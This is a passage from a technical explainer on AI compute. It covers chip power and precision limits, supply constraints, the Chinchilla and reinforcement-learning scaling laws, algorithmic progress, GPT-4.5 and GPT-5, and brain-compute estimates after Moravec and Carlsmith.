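All that power leaves the chip as heat. The V100 gave off about 0.4 watts per square millimetre of processor, and Rubin, if the reported rating is right, gives off at least 1.3. Google has cooled its training TPUs with liquid since 2018. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) uses a model fitted to the data sheets of 2,613 processors to estimate how much throughput a chip loses when limited cooling restricts its power. An 800-square-millimetre chip with 5-nanometre transistors could have about 1,000 times the throughput of the model's small, older baseline chip. With power capped at 800 watts, it reaches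 only about 300 times, because most of its transistors can't run at once.

Reducing precision has the firmest limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies Rubin's dense peak throughput by 8.75, but engineers can halve the number of bits only twice more, even if networks tolerate 2-bit numbers, which have four possible values, and 1-bit numbers, which have two. With block scaling, the gains would run out sooner, because each value would still need half a bit for its scale factor.

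### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, both at Princeton, asked how much of the progress in specialised chips was due to their designers. They divided each chip's improvement in performance by the improvement that its transistors alone would explain:

specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from better and more numerous transistors

For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per unit of area had risen 510-fold. Better transistors explained a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 from better design. The fastest video decoder was 64 times as fast as the slowest and had about 36 times as many transistors, but its specialisation return was below one. The frame rates of graphics chips had risen four- to sixfold in the games tested, with specialisation returns of 0.95 to 1.44.

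There are only so many ways to map a fixed calculation onto a fixed number of transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that once designers have found the good ones, an accelerator can improve only as fast as its transistors. Assuming that the 5-nanometre process would be the last, they projected that graphics chips would gain another 1.4× to 2.5× in performance. For image-recognition networks on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), which had already gained 22.5×, they projected a further 2.1× to 3.4×.

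The forecast was wrong about which manufacturing process would be the last, since Rubin uses a 3-nanometre one. Its neural-network data also came from four years of FPGAs, which are a poor guide to chips with matrix units. Fuchs and Wentzlaff themselves wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that returns were still improving in deep learning.

A crude version of their test, speed per transistor, gives different results for recent GPUs depending on numerical precision. From the H100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit speed rose 4.0-fold and the transistor count 4.2-fold, so design added nothing at that precision. In each chip's fastest dense format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for Rubin, speed rose 17.7-fold, or 4.2-fold per transistor. Fuchs and Wentzlaff were right about a fixed calculation, but the calculation changed because users accepted less precise numbers.

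Jouppi and colleagues replied in 2026 that TPUs had "hurdled the Accelerator Wall", citing the 3,600-fold growth in the speed of a pod. But the gain in 16-bit speed per chip accounts for only a factor of 50, which includes a second die and a move from 16-nanometre transistors to much finer ones. Without published transistor counts, nobody outside Google can work out how much of that gain came from design. The reply is convincing about whole machines, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff's claim was about what one chip can do with a given number of transistors. They had recommended system-level design as a way around the wall, so the pod fits their argument better than "hurdled" implies.

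### Dettmers's case that GPUs are nearly finished

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI known for methods of running models at low precision, made a stronger claim in his December 2025 post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argued that GPUs peaked in performance per dollar around 2018, and that manufacturers then added a series of features that they could add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, dedicated circuits for moving data, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit.

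He argues that smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much more than that of fetching numbers from far away, so memory takes up a growing share of both the chip and the effort. Drawing on his own research on precision, he also argues that below 4 bits, designers must trade memory savings against computing efficiency. He still expected gains from better racks and data centres, but thought they would run out in 2026 or 2027.

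Dettmers argues that each equal improvement in a model's quality requires multiplying the compute used. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could pay for these improvements with budgets that grew fairly slowly. If GPUs stop improving, budgets have to grow exponentially instead, which he expects to become physically infeasible after one or two more years.

The 2018 date doesn't fit Epoch AI's finding that performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, by a measure that gives little credit for shorter number formats. His list of one-off features holds up better, and it fits the fact that 16-bit speed per transistor has stalled since the H100.

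Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Fu argues that developers barely use the hardware they already own. Large training runs often reach only about 20% of peak speed, and inference often stays below 10%. Developers have also hardly begun to train in 4-bit formats. The models available at the end of 2025 did not yet reflect the newest hardware, because they had been trained on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs came into use.

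Fu's numbers leave room for growth, but this gain also happens only once. Going from 20% utilisation to the 56% measured in the smaller *Deep Ignorance* run would multiply training speed by 2.8. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training on Rubin could double it again, for a total of 5.6×, which is less than a year and a half of growth at 3.4× a year. The unused capacity in inference is harder to recover, because the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data from memory and better kernels can only partly fix that. When Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 for FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu again answered the claim about hardware by pointing to the room to raise utilisation. Both can be right, since Dettmers is describing the next chips and Fu the use of the current ones. Neither argument limits how many chips the industry can build, which is the weakest point in Dettmers's forecast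 of one or two years.

### Memory, packaging, wafers and power

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for at most 86 dies the size of the H100's, some of which are lost at the edge or to defects. Each Rubin needs two dies, so a million Rubins take at least 23,000 wafers. That is a tiny part of TSMC's total output of around 17 million wafers a year, but most of that output uses older processes, and AI processors share the capacity of the newest processes with phone and computer chips. A new factory takes years to build, so TSMC has to commit the money well before it knows the demand.

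HBM comes from only three large manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. One badly bonded layer can ruin a whole stack, so if each of 12 layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, only 89% of stacks work. HBM also takes far more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so a company that makes more HBM has less ordinary memory to sell to phone and PC makers.

Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, then joins the processor dies and the HBM on a shared base with very fine wiring. The base for a large accelerator is several times the size of the lithography field, so few fit on a wafer. A fault at this stage can waste finished dies and memory worth thousands of dollars. Capacity at all three steps has to grow together, because extra processor wafers are of no use without matching memory and packaging.

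Jouppi and colleagues report that, because power for new data centres is hard to secure, engineers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost. By Nvidia's figures, one gigawatt runs 400,000 Rubin chips. If a site's power connection is fixed, its computing capacity can grow only as fast as its chips' operations per joule.

### Could training keep growing until 2030?

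*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) estimated how large a single training run each of these constraints would allow by the end of the decade. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about 4× a year.

| Constraint | Available to one training run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
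| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | No fixed quantity | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because training proceeds in steps, and each step has to pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can process more text per step, but beyond some point adding more text to each step improves the model little, and the steps can't become arbitrarily short.

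Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Power was the tightest constraint. Shortages of packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were limiting chip production at the time, but Epoch AI expected the manufacturers' planned expansion to ease them.

Chip supply so far appears to be growing fast enough to meet the forecast. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million Nvidia GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply by speed, which implies a total of around 21 million H100-equivalents. If the total grows 3.4× a year, a developer with a tenth of it would have 100 million H100-equivalents, the central figure in the 2030 analysis, in early 2029.

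Supplying the power looks feasible but tight. A five-gigawatt site, the largest size in the analysis, could run 2 million Rubins, a chip that already exists. At 40% of their dense 8-bit peak, they would do 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days and could finish the projected run in under six months. At 16 bits the run would take about two years, so the conclusion depends on low-precision training.

Funding could be the first limit on growth. At the 2023 price, 100 million H100s would have cost $3 trillion. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the same capacity will cost about $430 billion in 2030, excluding buildings and power. The largest technology companies together were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres by 2026, but a single developer would need enough revenue to support spending on that scale.

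Demand may justify further growth in capacity. Epoch AI found in 2026 that token use has been growing about 10× a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity. It expects shortages first in work with long contexts, such as coding agents, and thinks many everyday users would move to smaller models while the price of the best ones rose. The demand figures are rough because they combine input with output tokens and large models with small ones. Efficiency gains could close part of the gap, though people also tend to find new uses for tokens as they get cheaper.

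### The announced roadmaps

Nvidia's plans rely more on adding silicon than on making it faster. In March 2025 it announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four dies in a package and a 4-bit speed of 100 PFLOP/s. Rubin reaches 50 PFLOP/s with two dies, so the announced speed per die is the same. Each Rubin Ultra package would have about a terabyte of memory, compared with Rubin's 288 GB. A rack called Kyber would hold 144 packages and draw around 600 kilowatts, or about 4,200 watts per package, including its share of the rack's other parts. Nvidia scheduled the next design, Feynman, for 2028 with a new generation of HBM.

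Huawei's chips are slower to start with, but the company has announced faster improvement. Under its September 2025 roadmap, 8-bit speed doubles with each generation, reaching 2 PFLOP/s with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and 4 PFLOP/s with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. The 970 would be about twice as fast as the H100, which came out six years earlier.

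## What more compute buys: the scaling experiments

More and faster chips help AI only if models improve when developers train them with more compute. Researchers test this with scaling experiments. They train many models that differ only in size, amount of training text and compute, measure each one's error, and fit a curve to predict the error of larger models.

The error is usually the cross-entropy loss. Researchers test a model on text that was not in its training data, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. If the model gave the right token a 10% probability, the loss is 2.3. If it gave 20%, the loss is 1.6.

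### Kaplan's curves and Chinchilla's correction

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The models' shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few per cent when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. Size, data and compute mattered much more, and the loss followed a power law in each. When compute was allocated optimally, the loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.050), so every hundredfold increase in compute cut it by 21%.

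According to their fit, most of the extra compute was best used to train larger models. With 100 times as much compute, the best model would be 29 times as large but trained on only 3.5 times as much text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues came to a different conclusion after training over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, each tenfold for a hundredfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Google DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also costs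 about a quarter as much to run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons later studies gave for the disagreement: Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and kept the warm-up phase of training at a fixed length.

Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

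where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The original fitted values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a published chart by converting each dot's colour back into a loss, then refitted the curve.

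| Quantity | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *α* | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| *β* | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this. The mistake also produced a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The refit agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper and with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, so the correction strengthened the central finding.

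More recent checks have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's key results hold under three readings of the original paper's ambiguous parameter counts. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic biases in the most widely copied of Chinchilla's three methods, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute. The biases cause errors when researchers extrapolate, particularly if *α* and *β* are far apart.

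### A hundredfold increase, worked through

The next table applies the refitted formula to three models with 20 tokens per parameter. Compute comes from the 6*ND* rule.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Model penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
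| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Making the model ten times larger cuts the model penalty to 10^(−0.348), or 45%, of its previous value, and using ten times as much text cuts the data penalty to 43%. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes 56% of the remaining loss above *E*. But *E* doesn't change, so the total loss falls by only 9% the first time and 4% the second.

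These returns are poor if judged by the loss alone. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. It argues that in any other field, a method that needed such increases for each visible improvement would be considered brute force that scales badly.

### Why a small fall in loss can be a large gain in ability

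The same formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. That is only 1.3% above Chinchilla's 1.974, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on the exam.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them test anything difficult. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the result of a calculation, and a better model gives the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 5%. The loss on that token falls by 2.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.029, or about 1.5%, even though the model has learned to calculate.

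Another reason is that errors compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that a model completes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. A model that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

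The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. To test these assumptions, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models in the same family stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

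Accuracy also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, and using larger models did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

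So the compounding argument is sound, but the simple formula doesn't reliably predict a particular model's loss. Developers also can't tell from a loss forecast which abilities will appear at which loss.

### Reinforcement learning: an S-shaped curve

After pre-training a model on text, developers now train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on this stage, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

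Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large scaling study of this stage, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems they had held back. This pass rate, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

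*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. In one comparison of recipes, *B* was 1.77 for one and 2.01 for another. With *B* = 2, a tenth of *C*_mid gives 1% of the possible gain and ten times *C*_mid gives 99%. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes within this hundredfold increase in compute, and the next hundredfold increase adds almost nothing.

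The best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the rest. Actual performance stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling depends on the model and the recipe. At one stage, computing the final layer in 32 bits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the chips that generated answers and the chips that trained the model on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other popular techniques only made the model approach its ceiling faster.

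*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most developers never reach the flat part of the curve, and compares the S-shape with a simpler rule in which the pass rate rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Both rules fitted the data almost perfectly. Both predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable on coding and planning, where training is noisier. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so a good fit there can't show where the ceiling is, or even that one is near. The simpler rule must eventually fail, because no pass rate can exceed 100%.

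### Compute spent on the answer

A developer can also spend more compute each time a model answers a question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this:

- running many independent attempts and choosing among them;
- having the model revise an answer step by step;
- letting the model itself decide how long to reason.

Independent attempts have the simplest curve. If each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

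1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*

Ten attempts raise a success rate of 5% to 40%, and a hundred raise it to 99.4%. Ten attempts raise a rate of 0.01% only to 0.1%, and at 90% there is little left to gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same three ranges and concludes that no single scaling exponent can cover all tasks. The formula also assumes that there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. A program can test code or check a numerical answer, but few such checks exist for a legal opinion or a business plan.

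The simple curve also treats each attempt as a fresh start. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) argues that an unfinished proof may already contain the right idea and need only more reasoning to work it out. The chance of success in the next block of reasoning then depends on what the model has already written, so the curve can predict poorly for long proofs.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a method of controlling how long a model reasons, in a model called s1-32B. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which usually leads the model to continue or check its work. To stop the model early, the software inserts the end marker itself. Scores on difficult reasoning tests rose with the amount of forced reasoning.

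*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute, then flattened at a point that depended on the task. For school and standard competition mathematics, accuracy flattened below 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in about ten seconds at its peak 16-bit speed. For harder tests, it flattened at much higher levels of compute.

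*Parcae* (2026) found a ceiling set during training. It studied models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly, so that running more loops uses more compute without adding parameters. The loss after *T* loops followed

*L*(*T*) = *L*_∞ + *Ze*^(−*zT*)

and stopped improving at about the number of loops used in training. These were small models of an unusual design, so the result may not apply to ordinary reasoning models. It does show one way in which training can limit what extra compute at answering time achieves.

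*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that the gains usually last only for the question at hand, and the computation must be repeated for every new question. Searching over many partial answers can be much slower than simpler methods, with little added benefit.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers deliberately use far more to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Llama 3-70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. Developers who expect to run many attempts per question have a further reason to train a small model for longer, because ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one by a 70-billion-parameter model.

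### Separating hardware, ideas and data

The curves so far hold the training method fixed, but methods have also improved. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If a method reaches the old loss with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10×.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated from hundreds of past language models that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their data, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a decade. Faster chips account for only about two of the seven, based on a fit by Del Sozzo and colleagues in which 16-bit chip speed grows about 130-fold in ten years. The other five came mainly from using more chips and running them for longer.

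Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers with and without the main inventions of the period, such as newer optimisers, activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most of these inventions gave less than a twofold gain. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7× over their older baseline, but the measured total was 7.9× because the improvements overlapped. Even after adding estimates from other studies for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, they could explain a gain of less than 100× at small scale.

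They found most of the rest by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, because the transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute grows. If the loss above *E* falls as *C*^(−*a*) for the old design and *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, the gain from switching is proportional to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). If *a* is 70% of *b*, for instance, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

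Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers is 352×. Moving from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text gives another 3.7×, and improvements that work equally well at any scale give a further 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×. Measured in logarithms, the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

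This makes it impossible to divide the credit neatly between ideas and hardware. A developer who kept an LSTM would have gained much less from bigger computers, and the transformer would have helped much less on a small computer. It also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about 2×.

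The study's weak point is its extrapolation from small models, because scale dependence might itself change at larger scales. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho, reviewing an earlier version of the study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objected that it used LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to draw conclusions about budgets around a million times larger.

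*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed ideas that suit large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for and found other ideas. If that is right, a halt in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress less than Gundlach and colleagues fear.

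A third ingredient is data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued that cleaner and better-targeted training text explains most of the progress credited to algorithms. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training every combination of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data gave a 12× gain and better models a 3.7× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together they gave about 15×, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

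This was also a small-scale test, scored on fairly easy questions. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which can absorb more text. They also think better designs have mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small run can't measure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1× |
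| Patel and Han | Public models and data, 2019–2025, at small scale | 1.57× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Ho's range is wide because past estimates of efficiency gains run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Most of these estimates rely on a few models whose training compute outsiders have to guess. Another difficulty is that tests become too easy within a few years. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many models and tests on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

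### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a large-scale case where ability did not rise with compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 6 to 30 times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵. The model disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

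GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 did better on coding, search and many other useful tasks. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

Epoch AI's explanation is that spending on reinforcement learning for reasoning improved models more than the same spending on pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on everything after it. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though the figure varies between tests. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later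 training. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and suitable problems than OpenAI had while competitors were gaining on it.

This is consistent with the scaling curves, which predict the effect of enlarging a model without changing the method, because OpenAI changed the method. But it means that the compute used in the final training run can't be used to compare the abilities of models built with different methods. OpenAI also did not need less compute overall. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and reasoning models also use more compute per answer.

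In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of the pre-training budget, it would equal that budget after eight months, and each further increase would then take as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

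### The bitter lesson and Hooker's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known general argument for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to program in what experts knew. This helped for a while, but programs based on large-scale search or learning later overtook theirs. He considered search and learning the two methods that can keep using more compute.

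Khatri and colleagues found a small version of this pattern. Some reinforcement-learning recipes that did best with little compute had lower performance ceilings and fell behind as compute increased. But people designed the winning recipe, and choices such as its loss function and numerical precision determined how much the extra compute could achieve. Ideas can still matter a great deal under Sutton's lesson, which is about which ideas last.

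Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led Cohere's research lab, thinks the link between compute and ability is weakening. Proposed regulations that apply above a certain amount of training compute are based on the assumption that compute signals risk, so Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship is uncertain and changing fast, because small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises her evidence. Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters, and two years of entries on a public leaderboard show the same trend. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance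 on actual tasks.

Parameter counts exaggerate the first contrast. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so by the 6*ND* rule Llama used about a fifth of the compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula still predicts a higher loss for Llama (2.02) than for Falcon (1.93), which would put Falcon ahead on the leaderboard if loss determined rank. Llama's better data and methods must have made up the difference. Such comparisons support Hooker's claim that compute is a poor guide to which of two models from different years or laboratories is better.

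When models are made by the same method at different sizes, the larger one still does better, as in Sinha and colleagues' tests of long tasks and Khatri and colleagues' larger reinforcement-learning run. Comparisons that don't hold the method fixed can't show that extra compute has stopped helping. The experiments support a fairly predictable return from compute for a fixed method, though each further gain in pre-training takes steeply more compute, and gains in the other two uses visibly level off. Better methods and data have repeatedly increased what a given amount of compute achieves.

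The years after GPT-4 come closest to a test of whether models can improve without much larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that for two and a half years, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Yet its comparison of benchmark scores shows dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it does from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This supports Hooker's argument if compute means only the final training run. But in the same period laboratories also ran far more experiments, generated training data with other models and used more compute on each answer, and no outsider has the figures to work out how much of the improvement came from that.

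## How the chips compare with the human brain

The scaling experiments measure how a model improves with compute, but not how much compute a machine would need to match a person. The human brain is the only known system that can do everything a person does, so forecasters have tried to estimate how many operations per second it performs. They could then use hardware trends to predict when a computer that fast will be available at a given price. Even a rough estimate is useful because hardware improves exponentially. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about eight years.

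Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it for the brain. Each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reckoned that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

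1 million × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from the retina gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. In an earlier estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³ instructions per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030.

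Computing hardware matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power by the time he had predicted. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, did 1.25 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, and by 2020 it cost about $10,000. (Moravec's estimate was in instructions, which aren't quite the same as FLOPs, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Moravec had argued that computing power set the pace of AI, but nobody had software that would let a V100 do what a person does.

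### Counting synapses and spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

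His main method is to count events in the brain's cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes to the next neuron through a synapse, a junction between the two cells, and raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The size of the change depends on the strength of the synapse, which works much like a weight in an artificial network.

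| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP for each of these | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP would be enough if all that matters is adding the synapse's strength to the cell's voltage. Modeling how the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds takes 40 FLOP by one published estimate, and the figure of 100 covers that with some room for complications.

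Carlsmith's spike rates are lower than those in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed about 100 spikes a second. He based them mostly on the brain's energy use. He cites one calculation in which an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

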